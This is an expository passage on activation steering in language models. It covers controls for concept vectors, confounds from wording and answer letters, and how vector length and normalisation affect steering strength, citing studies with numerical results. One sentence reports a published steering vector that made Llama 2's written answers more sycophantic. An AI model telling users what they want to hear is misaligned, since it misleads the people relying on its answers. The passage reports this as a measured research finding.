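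### Concept steering in 17 models

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) applied the random, rival and null controls to 17 models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The models with up to 14 billion parameters were tested on 24 concepts in 12 pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo, piano and dinosaur, or freedom and justice. Each vector was the mean activation over a few sentences about the concept minus the mean over ten neutral sentences, scaled in proportion to the model's activation norm.

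They added the vector while the model read neutral openings such as "My favourite … is", and measured

log p(words for the target) − log p(words for the rival)

For Paris, the target words were "Paris", "France", "Eiffel" and "French". A concept passed if its own vector raised this difference, the rival's vector lowered it, and random vectors did neither. These effects were judged against a null distribution from shuffled labels or made-up concepts.

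Steering still worked in the five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, where between 71% and 100% of the concepts passed. The average effect was above zero in all five, and in the five models of 24 billion parameters or more. Steering worked better for concrete concepts than for abstract ones. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the effect was 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstractions.

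When vector lengths were comparable and the layer was properly chosen, the slope of steering strength across the Qwen3 models was 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73, which is compatible with either no trend or a moderate rise. With an uncorrected procedure, steering had seemed to grow steadily stronger as the models got larger.

Wu and colleagues' controls do not show that the Paris vector represents more than the word "Paris". Many of the sentences used to build the vector named the city, and the score counted mentions of the name. As a further test, Wu and colleagues suggest leaving the name out, much like the test with held-out words described earlier for joy.

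### Risk or large numbers

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether wording explains a steering effect. They tried to make four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters take more risks in two games from psychology. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how many times to pump a balloon. Each extra card or pump can earn more but risks a loss. The models also answered two questionnaires, one on personality and one on willingness to take risks.

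Vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taking person changed the questionnaire answers but not the gameplay. They beat the random vectors in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests and none of 40 game tests. Anyone using only questionnaires would have concluded that these vectors control risk-taking.

Vectors built from direct instructions seemed to do both. They beat the random vectors in 11 of 16 game tests and 24 of 32 questionnaire tests. But one of the instructions was "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", which asks for a large number as well as for risk. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore computed twelve lexical control directions, each a difference of means between texts that differ in some feature of wording. They included:

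- "Always turn over many cards" against the same sentence with "few", which varies the quantity without mentioning risk.
- An instruction to choose a large number against one to choose a small number, read on unrelated questions such as how many copies to print.
- A statement about counting 47 books against one about 2 books, which mentions a quantity but doesn't ask for one.
- Turning over 12 cards against opening 12 boxes, which varies the game's vocabulary and keeps the number fixed.

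Other directions covered bare numerals, the format of a questionnaire and agreement with its items.

The quantity directions steered the games more strongly than the risk command. The "many cards" direction had an effect of 2.9 on the card game, against 1.9 for the command, and the equivalent direction for pumps had an effect of 1.5 on the balloon game, against 0.55. The vocabulary direction had no more effect than random vectors. In all four models, the risk command's vector was closer to "many cards" than to the vector from a differently worded risk instruction.

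Kocielnik and colleagues then removed all twelve directions from the instruction vectors. About 65% of the effect on the questionnaires remained, but only 32% of the effect on the games did (95% interval 18% to 47%), and the effect on the games was no longer outside the range of random vectors. So the instruction vectors contained something about risk besides quantity, but it mostly affected the models' answers about themselves.

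Turning over many cards is the risky choice in the card game, so removing the quantity direction may have removed part of the intended behaviour along with the confound, as Kocielnik and colleagues partly acknowledge. A game in which the cautious choice is the larger number would separate risk-taking from quantity.

The strongest vectors in the games came from the models' own play. Each was the mean activation in situations where a model tended to turn over many cards, minus the mean in situations where it tended to turn over few. These vectors kept 74% of their effect after the lexical removal. But a vector from one game had only 7% as much effect on the other game as that game's own vector, so these vectors hardly represent risk-taking in general either.

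### The judgement or the letter

Multiple-choice prompts create a similar confound. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in its setting. For instance, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. The researchers computed Contrastive Activation Addition vectors from prompts where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, so a vector towards "expected" might represent either that judgement or just the letter C.

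To test whether each vector carried the intended concept, Gao and colleagues kept the vector fixed and changed what the letters stood for. The table gives the average shift towards the original target letter and the average shift towards the letter that now has the target meaning. Both shifts are changes in log-likelihood relative to the contrasting answer, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length.

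| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

An ordinary evaluation measures only the first row, which can't distinguish the two explanations. In every other row, the vector favoured the old letter more than the meaning. When the options were reordered on the page, the effect followed the letter, not its position. The effect also carried over, more weakly, to the labels X/Y/Z and 1/2/3, so a vector that had favoured C now favoured Z or 3.

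A small part of the vector produced almost all of the letter effect. For each prompt, Gao and colleagues computed the change in the activation that would most favour one letter over another, then found the 4 to 16 dimensions that captured most of these changes. The part of the vector in those dimensions had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length, but added alone it produced 96.3% of the letter effect. The rest of the vector produced 1.0%.

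This result also shows that an ordinary random control can be easy to beat, and that a control that disturbs the output as much as v does is a harder test. Random vectors outside those few dimensions hardly changed the models' answers, while random vectors inside them changed the answers nearly as much overall as the real component did, but without favouring the target letter.

Removing the letter component did not reveal a judgement vector, since the remainder still barely moved the answers towards the meaning. Computing the vector at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen any options, did not reveal one either. It cut the letter effect by 98%, but the effect on meaning was also close to zero.

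The letter did not always have more effect than the meaning. When Gao and colleagues varied letters, meanings and row order together, the Qwen model followed the meaning more than the letter. On another dataset, where models rated actions as bad, ok or good, the meaning had the stronger effect on average across the four models under all five new assignments. Researchers therefore have to test what a vector steers for each model and task.

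The remedy is the one that cancelled "Yes" and "No" in the persona dataset. Gao and colleagues averaged the vectors computed under all six assignments of meanings to letters, then scaled the average back to the original length. The original vector had favored the letter over the meaning by 0.58 on average over all their test conditions. The averaged vector favored the meaning by 0.96.

They also tested published Contrastive Activation Addition vectors on free text from two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector, which strongly raised the refusing option in multiple-choice questions, did not increase refusals in written answers. The vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) made written answers more sycophantic by 1.11 points on a ten-point scale, but did not increase sycophancy in multiple-choice answers.

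### Wrong layer or wrong strength

A vector that carries the intended concept can still steer badly if it is added at the wrong layer or strength. When Wu and colleagues fixed the layer at two-thirds of each Qwen3 model's depth and used one strength throughout, as few as 25% of concepts passed. When they instead chose the layer and strength on some of the concepts and scored the others, pass rates were 71% or more. Choosing and scoring on the same concepts would have exaggerated the effect, because the best of many settings scores well partly by chance.

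The other studies answer this reply to different degrees:

- Torop and colleagues tried more than 40 strengths for each vector, from −200 to 200, and left out those that damaged the output. A strength that is too low also can't explain an effect in the wrong direction.
- Kocielnik and colleagues repeated their main tests at strengths from 0.5 to 8. The personality and risk descriptions still failed to move the games reliably, and the instruction vectors without their lexical part never beat the random ones. They drew new random effects at each strength, which was necessary because at 8 random vectors disturbed the questionnaires five to nine times as much as at 1.
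- Gao and colleagues tested four depths with vectors of equal length. Here the layer did matter. Halfway up the stack the meaning had a slight advantage, and at the three later depths the letter won.
- Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered at layer 12 and show a range of strengths only for the mean of the probes. Fisher's discriminant might do better elsewhere, although it was already causing refusals and repetition.

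Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models the same descriptions of risk-taking people as ordinary prompts, without steering. The prompts had much larger effects than the vectors, but they too changed the questionnaire answers far more than how the models played the games. A badly chosen layer or steering strength therefore can't be the only reason the vectors had a weak effect on the games.

### The choice of comparison words

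Even a vector that passes all these tests is not *the* vector for a word. If μ is the word's mean activation and μ_C is the mean for a comparison set C, then

v_C = μ − μ_C

Replacing C with another set D changes the vector by

v_D − v_C = μ_C − μ_D

The word itself does not appear on the right, so the change is the same for every word.

Of the two vectors for sports stories, the one computed against general text represented both sports and stories, and the one computed against other stories represented only sports. Both are correct differences of means, so the first vector hasn't failed if a model steered with it writes a story with no sport in it.

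A larger comparison set makes μ_C less noisy, but it doesn't remove the difference between kinds of comparison sets, such as general text and stories.

An experimenter can test whether the vector carries the intended concept by rebuilding it with a different comparison set and repeating the steering. For joy, one version might use only neutral controls such as "closed" and "folder", and another only sad words such as "wept". If both versions make the text more joyful, the effect doesn't depend on either set. If only the first does, its effect may have come from emotion in general.

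Comparing the vector with a rival concept's vector also helps, if both use the same comparison set. For example, the vectors for Paris and Tokyo then contain the same −μ_C, so any difference between their effects at the same α must come from the two cities' means.

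## What the length of the unnormalised vector means

The vectors for Paris and Tokyo can differ in length even when they share a comparison set. If the Tokyo vector is three times as long, the same α moves activations three times as far, so comparing the two at the same α is fair only if the difference in length is meaningful. As the two-dimensional example with joy showed, the length of v is the distance between the control mean and the anchor mean, and adding v at α = 1 moves the control mean exactly onto the anchor mean.

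### The smallest edit that matches the means

Other edits would do this too, such as replacing every control activation with the anchor mean. The argument for adding v is that it disturbs the activations least.

To prove this, let h be the activation at a random control token, and let E stand for an average over all of them. Let f be any edit, however complicated, whose results average to the anchor mean, so that E f(h) = μ₊. The edit changes one activation by f(h) − h, and the average change is

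E f(h) − E h = μ₊ − μ₋ = v

For any collection of vectors, the mean squared length equals the squared length of the mean plus the mean squared distance from the mean. For the changes that f makes, this gives

E‖f(h) − h‖² = ‖v‖² + E‖(f(h) − h) − v‖²

The last term cannot be negative, so

E‖f(h) − h‖² ≥ ‖E f(h) − E h‖² = ‖v‖²

The two sides are equal only if f changes every control activation by exactly v.

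Two control tokens with one-dimensional activations of 0 and 2 have a mean of 1, so if the anchor mean is 5, v is 4. Adding v gives 4 and 6, which average 5, and the mean squared change is 16. Replacing both activations with 5 gives the same average, but the changes are 5 and 3, so the mean squared change is 17. Replacement also erases the difference between the two tokens, which adding v preserves.

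The proof supports a constant shift more firmly than it supports α = 1. If the target were halfway between the two means, the same argument would make 0.5v the smallest edit. The reason to choose α = 1 is that its target, the anchor mean, is where the model's own activations lie, on average, when the concept is present. "Smallest" refers to distance between activations, so a small edit can still change the text a great deal if the later layers are sensitive to it.

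Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, proved a version of this result for affine edits, which multiply the activation by a matrix and then add a vector. Among the affine edits that give the two classes equal means, the one with the least mean squared change adds the difference of the means. Researchers were already steering with such vectors, but according to Singh and colleagues the practice had lacked a theoretical justification. They credit Belrose with deriving a similar result at about the same time. The inequality above extends the result to nonlinear edits.

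Singh and colleagues edit only the activations that belong to the source class. In their toxicity experiment, they add the vector only where an activation is closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. Mean-shift steering usually has no such test, so it also pushes activations that already express the concept.

### Matching the spread as well as the mean

Two sets of activations can have the same mean but different spreads. Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics, studies how to turn one distribution into another while moving points as little as possible, measured here by the mean squared distance moved. Any plan that turns the controls' distribution into the anchors' also matches their means, so by the inequality above, its mean squared distance is at least ‖v‖². Adding v turns one into the other with exactly that mean squared distance if the anchors' distribution is the controls'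 distribution shifted by v. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, point out that steering with a difference of means implicitly assumes the distributions are related in this way.

If both distributions are Gaussian, the lowest possible cost has a formula:

W² = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² + B(Σ₋, Σ₊)

W is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions. B measures how much their covariances differ and is zero only when they are equal. In one dimension, with standard deviations σ₋ and σ₊, B is (σ₊ − σ₋)², and the cheapest plan sends h to

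T(h) = μ₊ + (σ₊/σ₋)(h − μ₋)

Suppose the controls have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the anchors have mean 4 and standard deviation 2. Adding v = 4 moves controls at −1 and 1 to 3 and 5, while the transport plan moves them to 2 and 6. Both pairs have mean 4, but only the transport plan's pair has the anchors' standard deviation of 2. The mean squared distance moved is 17 under the transport plan and 16 when adding v.

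In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025) found that activations for toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma2-2B have different standard deviations. They warn that a mean shift can therefore overshoot or undershoot and leave some activations outside their usual range. Their method rescales each dimension separately before shifting it.

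Singh and colleagues tested whether matching the spread helps, using a second edit that matches both the means and the covariances. For Gaussian distributions, this edit is the optimal transport plan. In one experiment, they moved the activations for men's biographies towards those for women's, then trained a classifier to predict each person's profession from the activations. The gender gap in the table is the typical difference, across 28 professions, between how often the classifier correctly identifies men's and women's professions. In another experiment, they steered GPT-2 large away from toxic continuations.

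| Measure (lower is better) | No edit | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| Gender gap, GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Gender gap, Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| Proportion of toxic continuations, GPT-2 large | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Perplexity of the continuations | 24.66 | 28.00 | 30.70 |

Matching the covariances helped in each of these cases, though it made the generated text somewhat less natural. In another experiment, on dialect bias in sentiment classification, the two edits did about equally well. Part of the advantage in the table could come from the size of the change, because the second edit necessarily changes the activations more than the first. A mean shift with α above 1 might have closed some of the gap in toxicity, but it might also have raised the perplexity.

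*MidSteer* (2026) offers another alternative to matching means, besides matching whole distributions. It replaces one concept with another while changing as little as possible outside the directions that carry the concept. By that standard, a shift that also includes a topic difference is a poor edit even if it matches the means exactly.

### Steered tokens are not control tokens

The guarantee at α = 1 applies to the control tokens, but steering usually changes activations at other tokens. If the activations in the new text average μ, adding v moves their mean to μ + v, which differs from the anchor mean by μ − μ₋. For example, the controls for joy were words such as "closed" and "folder" in stories about people laughing, but the steered text might be an email about a delivery, and the experimenter may add v at every comma and "the".

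Missing the anchor mean is partly desirable here, since nobody wants every token in the email to resemble an average of "laughed" and "delight". The size of the step still carries over, so the email's activations move as far as the average distance between neutral and joyful words in the examples. Whether that distance suits an email has to be tested. Singh and colleagues suspect a mismatch of this kind in their toxicity experiment, where other methods did better. They computed their edits from the last tokens of full sentences but applied them at every step of generation.

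Steering at several layers also breaks the guarantee. Suppose v has length 4 and the same direction at layers 10 and 11. Adding it at layer 10 moves the control mean onto the anchor mean. Most of that shift is still in the residual stream at layer 11, so adding v again there moves the mean nearly 4 units too far. Rodríguez and colleagues avoid this by computing the edit for the first layer, applying it, and rerunning the examples before they compute the edit for the next layer.

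### Disagreement makes the vector shorter

The difference within a single pair is usually much longer than v. With dᵢ for the difference in pair i, the rule used in the proof gives

‖v‖² = mean ‖dᵢ‖² − mean ‖dᵢ − v‖²

For pair differences of a given length, v is longest when they all point in the same direction, because the formula subtracts their variation around the mean. If half the differences are (4, 3) and half are (4, −3), each has length 5. Their mean is (4, 0), which has length 4, and the formula gives its squared length as 25 − 9 = 16.

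More generally, if every difference has length L and the average cosine between two different ones is c, then the mean of many differences, v, has length about L√c. With an average cosine of 0.25, v is about half as long as each difference.

Braun measured this shortening in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 500 pairs for each of 36 behaviours. The pair differences were on average about twice as long as v for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all the differences within a dataset had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines between differences of about 0.25 and less than 0.06.

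This is a reason to keep the length. When the examples' differences point in different directions, v is short, so steering at α = 1 adds only the small shift they have in common. Rescaling every vector to the same length would make the shift equally large whether the differences barely align or nearly all align.

The average of a set of difference vectors can be much shorter than the vectors themselves. In *Semantic properties of English nominal pluralization*, Shafaei-Bajestan, Moradipour-Tari and colleagues (2022) took the static word vectors for 14,699 nouns and subtracted each singular from its plural. The lengths of these differences ranged from 1.1 to 6.8, with a median of 2.88. Their average had a length of only 0.64, shorter than any of the individual differences. If we take 2.88 as the typical length, only about 5% of the squared length was common to all nouns.

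Adding this average to the singulars necessarily moves their mean exactly onto the mean of the plurals. But when Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues added it to each of 11,749 singulars, the word nearest to the result was always the singular itself rather than its plural.

The differences pointed in different directions partly because the change from singular to plural depends on the kind of noun. The differences for fruits resembled one another, as did those for vehicles. The average differences within 411 such classes had a mean length of 1.2, almost twice the length of the overall average. Adding the class average to the singular put the correct plural among the two nearest words for 79% of the nouns, compared with 70% for the overall average and 61% with nothing added.

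The same thing can happen with steering. In the example with (4, 3) and (4, −3), adding (4, 0) gets the mean right but leaves every token 3 units from its partner. Abdullaev and colleagues found such clusters in the activations of language models, for instance among different kinds of harmful request. Their method computes a separate shift for each cluster and adds a blend of these shifts to each new activation, weighted towards the nearest clusters. In tests on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, it controlled behaviour better than a single shift.

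### A few long differences can dominate

Each difference also contributes to the mean in proportion to its length. Suppose 95 pairs differ by (1, 0) and five differ by (0, 10). The mean is (0.95, 0.5), so 5% of the pairs account for about a fifth of its squared length. If the experimenter first rescales each difference to length one, the mean becomes (0.95, 0.05), which points in almost the same direction as the differences of the 95 pairs.

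*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) tried this rescaling on Gemma 3 27B. It improved steering for 12 of 20 concepts and never reduced the score by more than a point. The largest gain, 6.54 points, was for a concept about the Golden Gate Bridge, where a few differences were roughly ten times as long as the others. The lengths varied less in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.3 70B, and for those models the paper recommends the ordinary average. Braun's lengths had a single peak, with no separate group of very long differences.

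Rescaling each difference before averaging is a bigger change than rescaling v afterwards. It alters the direction, and the result is no longer the difference between two means, so adding it does not move one mean onto the other. The result also depends on which control is paired with which anchor, whereas v is the same for every pairing.

### Sampling noise makes the vector longer

An experimenter never has the true means, only averages over the tokens that were collected. Write v̂ for the vector computed from n₊ anchor tokens and n₋ control tokens, and v for the true difference. If the tokens are independent,

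E‖v̂‖² = ‖v‖² + tr Σ₊/n₊ + tr Σ₋/n₋

The trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances across all dimensions. The two noise terms appear because each sample mean differs from its true mean by a random error, and after squaring, errors in any direction add to the length on average.

These terms can be large because there are so many dimensions. In a model with 4,000 of them, a variance of just 0.1 in each gives a trace of 400. Suppose both traces are 400 and v has a true length of 5:

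| Tokens on each side | Expected squared length | Approximate length | Approximate cosine with the true v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 + 25 + 25 = 75 | 8.7 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 25 + 1 + 1 = 27 | 5.2 | 0.96 |

With 16 tokens in each set, the vector is about 70% too long, so length alone is not evidence of a strong concept. Two random sets of tokens with no true difference would give a vector of length 7.1 here. The shuffled-label control from the previous section measures this baseline.

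Almost all of the extra length is at right angles to v. The component of v̂ along v is still 5 on average, because errors in the sample means are as likely to point along v as against it. Adding the raw vector therefore shifts the activation by the right amount along v on average, plus a random error that shrinks as the sample grows. Rescaling v̂ to length 5 would reduce this error, but it would also reduce the component along v to about 2.9 with 16 tokens and 4.8 with 400. With rescaled vectors, the same α would therefore have a larger effect when more tokens were collected.

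Taking the controls from the same sentences as the anchors reduces the noise. Suppose each of 16 sentences supplies one anchor and one control, and differences between sentences account for half of each trace. Both tokens in a sentence share that sentence's contribution, so it cancels when the means are subtracted. The expected squared length then falls from 75 to 25 + 12.5 + 12.5 = 50, a length of about 7.1. But several anchors from one sentence are not independent, since they may all express the same sort of joy, so 16 anchors from four sentences contain less information than 16 anchors from 16 sentences.

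Experimenters can estimate the excess length without knowing the traces, by splitting the examples in half and computing a vector from each half. The noise in the two vectors is independent, so their dot product equals ‖v‖² on average. Their cosine is then about

‖v‖² / E‖v̂‖²

where v̂ is a vector from one half, and each half's vector is too long by a factor of about one over the square root of the cosine.

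*From Stories to Features* (2026) provides figures for checking this. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues had language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception, and subtracted the mean activations. Two vectors computed from separate sets of eight stories per concept had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model, so a raw vector from eight stories would be about 1.5 times its true length. With 128 stories, the noise variance should be 16 times smaller. This predicts a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, which matches the measured range. For two halves of 500 stories each, the prediction is about 0.98, slightly below the measured 0.994 to 0.995.

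Detection needed far fewer examples than this. With eight stories per concept, the vectors already separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. A good detection score therefore doesn't mean the vector's direction or length has stabilised.

Noise also explains part of the result for plurals. The average class had 29 nouns, and the smallest had five. Averaging 29 unrelated differences of length 2.88 would give a vector of length 0.53, and averaging five would give 1.29, so the smallest classes could reach the reported mean length of 1.2 by chance. The better predictions from class averages suggest that the classes are real, but they aren't conclusive, because each noun's own difference was included in its class average.

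The vector's length therefore depends on the examples as well as the concept. Dilution, leakage into the controls and disagreement shorten it, and small samples lengthen it. A confound usually lengthens it too. In the topic example, the contaminated vector (2, 2) was longer than the clean vector (0, 2).

### Four ways to set the size

Researchers use at least four conventions for the size of the vector they add. The table compares them for two hypothetical vectors, A with a raw length of 4 and B with a raw length of 12, from a layer where activations have a norm of 100 and the mean activation has a length of 80. The mean is shorter than a typical activation for the same reason that v is shorter than a typical pair difference. Each entry gives the length added and, in brackets, that length as a multiple of the raw length.

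| Convention | Vector added | Example α | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | αv | 1 | 4 (1×) | 12 (1×) |
| Unit vector times a constant | αv/‖v‖ | 8 | 8 (2×) | 8 (0.67×) |
| Fraction of the activation norm | α‖h‖v/‖v‖ | 0.1 | 10 (2.5×) | 10 (0.83×) |
| Rescaled to the mean activation | α‖h̄‖v/‖v‖ | 1 | 80 (20×) | 80 (6.7×) |

With the raw convention, A and B both move their control means exactly onto their anchor means. The other three conventions give A and B equal lengths, so the fraction of the distance between its means that B covers is always a third of the fraction that A covers.

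*Steering Awareness* is one of the few papers that explain why they keep the raw length. It trains models to detect when they have been steered, and it leaves its vectors "deliberately unnormalized" so that the data, rather than a convention, determine the size that α multiplies. The trained Gemma 2 9B model almost never detected vectors at α below 1 but detected more than 90% of them at α = 2. A step of up to one raw length may look to the model like the ordinary difference between texts.

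When the same paper compares ways of computing vectors, it rescales them all to the average length of the difference-of-means vectors, so that only their directions differ. Otherwise, a method could have scored well just by producing longer vectors. After rescaling, the model detected 91% of the vectors from logistic regression, which pointed roughly the same way as the difference of means, and 1% of those from principal component analysis, which did not.

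Differences in raw vector length do not explain every difference in a vector's effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* injected vectors for 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, all at α = 4, and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The model detected some concepts far more often than others, and the paper ruled out vector length as the explanation.

The case against raw vectors is that a fixed α could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, because activation norms vary a lot with depth and between model families, as Xenos and colleagues note. They therefore set α as a fraction of the norm of each activation they edit. Scherbakov and colleagues use the average norm for the layer instead, which let them test 1,035 pairs of concepts in three models with only three strengths, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5.

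Venhoff and colleagues rescale their reasoning vectors to the size of the mean activation because the labelled stretches behind them differ in length, which could affect the size of the averages. Rescaling makes the behaviours comparable, but it also discards any real difference in how far apart the means are.

Even when steering vectors are scaled to unit length, different models can need very different multipliers. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* uses unit vectors but still needs strengths of 1 to 8 for Llama models and 10 to 80 for Qwen models, which it attributes to the much greater raw lengths of the Qwen vectors. Using the raw vectors would have accounted for at least some of that difference automatically, as would setting the strength as a fraction of the activation norm, if the norms differ in the same way.

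Wu and colleagues make the strongest case for making steering strengths comparable across models. In five Qwen3 models, the raw vector's length was between 0.12 and 0.27 of the activation norm, with no clear relation to model size. The same raw α therefore moved activations more than twice as far, relative to their norm, in one model as in another. This mismatch contributed to the apparent growth of steering with model size described earlier.

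The raw units were only part of the problem. Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a better measure of success. They tested raw and rescaled vectors, each with a fixed and a tuned layer and strength. None of the four combinations showed a significant trend, so correcting the measure alone was enough to remove the trend.

The disagreement is about what a given α should hold constant across models. A fixed fraction of the norm suits comparisons of how sensitive different models are to a push of the same relative size. The raw vector is better for studying what happens when activations move as far as they naturally differ between two kinds of token. That natural distance is 12% of the norm in one of Wu and colleagues' models and 27% in another, and treating the two as equal would hide a real difference between the models.

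Rodríguez and colleagues have another objection to an ordinary multiplier, which is that it has no upper limit and is hard to interpret. They use a strength λ between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the activation alone and 1 applies the whole edit. For a mean shift, this gives

(1 − λ)h + λ(h + v) = h + λv

which is the ordinary steering rule with λ in place of α. A raw vector therefore already has the scale they ask for, as long as α stays between 0 and 1. Going beyond 1 takes the control mean past the anchor mean, and at high enough strengths the text deteriorates.

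### When rescaling makes no difference

For a single vector, the choice between raw and unit length matters only if something restricts α. Since

αv = (α‖v‖) · v/‖v‖

adding the raw vector at strength α is the same edit as adding the unit vector at strength α‖v‖. For vector A, a raw strength of 2 equals a unit strength of 8, and for vector B it equals 24. If an experimenter tunes α freely for each vector, both conventions offer exactly the same edits and have the same best result. A paper that reports the length of v and the average activation norm along with α lets readers convert its strengths into other units.

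Experimenters try a short list of strengths, and the convention determines which ones. Xenos and colleagues try fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At a norm of 100, the raw lengths of A and B correspond to fractions of 0.04 and 0.12. The smallest nonzero fraction on the list gives an edit 2.5 times the raw length of A, so this search would never test A at its raw length.

Scaling by each token's own norm adds a vector of a different length from token to token, so no fixed α is equivalent to it. If half the activations have a norm of 50 and half have a norm of 150, a fraction of 0.04 adds vectors of length 2 and 6. Their average is 4, the same as adding A everywhere, but the mean squared change is 20 instead of 16. By the inequality at the start of this section, a constant shift moves the mean just as far with a smaller mean squared change.

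Normalisation also matters when an experimenter adds two vectors with one shared α. Suppose A and B are at right angles and B is about three times as long as A. The sum of the raw vectors has a cosine of 0.95 with B and 0.32 with A, while the sum of the unit vectors has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Normalising the vectors therefore changes the direction of the combined edit, and no single value of α can undo that.

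## What happens as the added vector gets longer

Doubling α doubles the length of the added vector but rarely doubles the effect on the text. One reason is the Norm step in the layer equations, which rescales a copy of the activation before it enters attention or the MLP. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, note that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all use RMSNorm for this step. RMSNorm divides the activation by the root mean square of its values, then multiplies each dimension by a fixed number learned in training. Two activations that point the same way therefore give attention or the MLP the same input, even if their lengths differ.

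### Turning and stretching

Take an activation of length 100 and a vector v of length 20 at right angles to it. Adding αv makes a right-angled triangle with sides 100 and 20α, so

angle turned = arctan(20α / 100)

new length = √(100² + (20α)²)

The next layer receives the total after it is rescaled to 100. The last column of the table gives the size of the original activation's contribution to that rescaled total.

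| α | Angle turned | New length | Original content as read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 11° | 102 | 98 |
| 5 | 45° | 141 | 71 |
| 10 | 63° | 224 | 45 |
| 20 | 76° | 412 | 24 |

Raising α from 0 to 1 turns the activation by 11°, but raising it from 10 to 11 turns it by only another 2°, and no α can turn it past 90°. The rest of the activation stays the same in the residual stream but shrinks in the copy that the layers read. At α = 5, everything the model had computed about the text is at 71% of its former size in that copy.

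The size of the turn also depends on the starting angle. When α = 5, an activation of length 100 that starts at 60° from v turns by 30°, compared with 45° for one that starts perpendicular to v. One that starts at 120° turns by 60° and ends at its original length of 100, because the addition first shortens an activation that points away from v and then lengthens it.

Later layers have less influence on a longer activation, even though they take only its direction as input. This is because each layer adds its output to the full residual stream, not to the rescaled copy. An output of length 20 at right angles to the stream turns an activation of length 100 by 11°, but one of length 141 by only 8°.

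### The strength theorems

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how a difference-of-means vector changes a model's predictions as α grows. The proofs rely on major simplifications. Each concept is a set of tokens, no token belongs to two concepts, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context that shares its concept than after one that doesn't. The model has no normalisation and no layers above the edit. It maps each context to a vector, multiplies that vector by a matrix to get a score for every token, and has learned the training probabilities perfectly.

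Under these assumptions, steering has a simple form. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. Adding αv then changes the probability of z from p(z) to

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The raw length has an exact meaning here. At α = 1, each token's probability is multiplied by its typical ratio between the two kinds of context, before everything is rescaled to add up to one.

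As α increases, a token gains probability as long as its M is above the current average M, weighted by the steered probabilities. That average also rises with α and eventually exceeds the M of most tokens, so their probabilities rise to a peak and then fall. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability.

The probability of the whole target concept never falls as α increases, and it follows a roughly S-shaped curve. Suppose the concept starts at a probability of 1%, all its tokens have the same M, and every other token's M is lower by 2. Each unit of α then multiplies the concept's odds by e², or about 7.4:

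| α | Probability of the concept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 97% |

Equal increases in α add 6 percentage points at the bottom of the curve, 44 in the middle and 17 near the top. Someone who tried only α = 1 might conclude that the vector has little effect.

The third theorem concerns the cost, measured by cross-entropy, the loss that models are trained to minimise. For small α, the loss on the training text rises by

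½ α² × (average variance of M)

where the variance is taken over the tokens the unsteered model might produce next. There is no term in α itself because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum. Near zero, then, the benefit grows in proportion to α and the cost in proportion to α², which makes small steps cheap. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms overall performance, but the standard here is the original training text. Some of that "harm" is just the intended change, since a model steered towards joy ought to be worse at predicting sad sentences.

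For real transformers, with normalisation, they prove a separate result about very large α. If the vector is added at every position, the final scores approach those the model would produce from v alone:

scores → Norm(v) · (output weights)

Later layers normalise their inputs, so their outputs stay bounded as α grows, and the added vector αv eventually outweighs everything else. The prompt then has no influence on the next token, and the loss stops rising because the prediction no longer changes.

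Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to models with 8 billion, and on 12 concepts such as joy, depression and medicine. As predicted, the loss was U-shaped around zero and leveled off at large strengths. The probabilities of individual tokens also mostly rose and fell as predicted. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for medicine.

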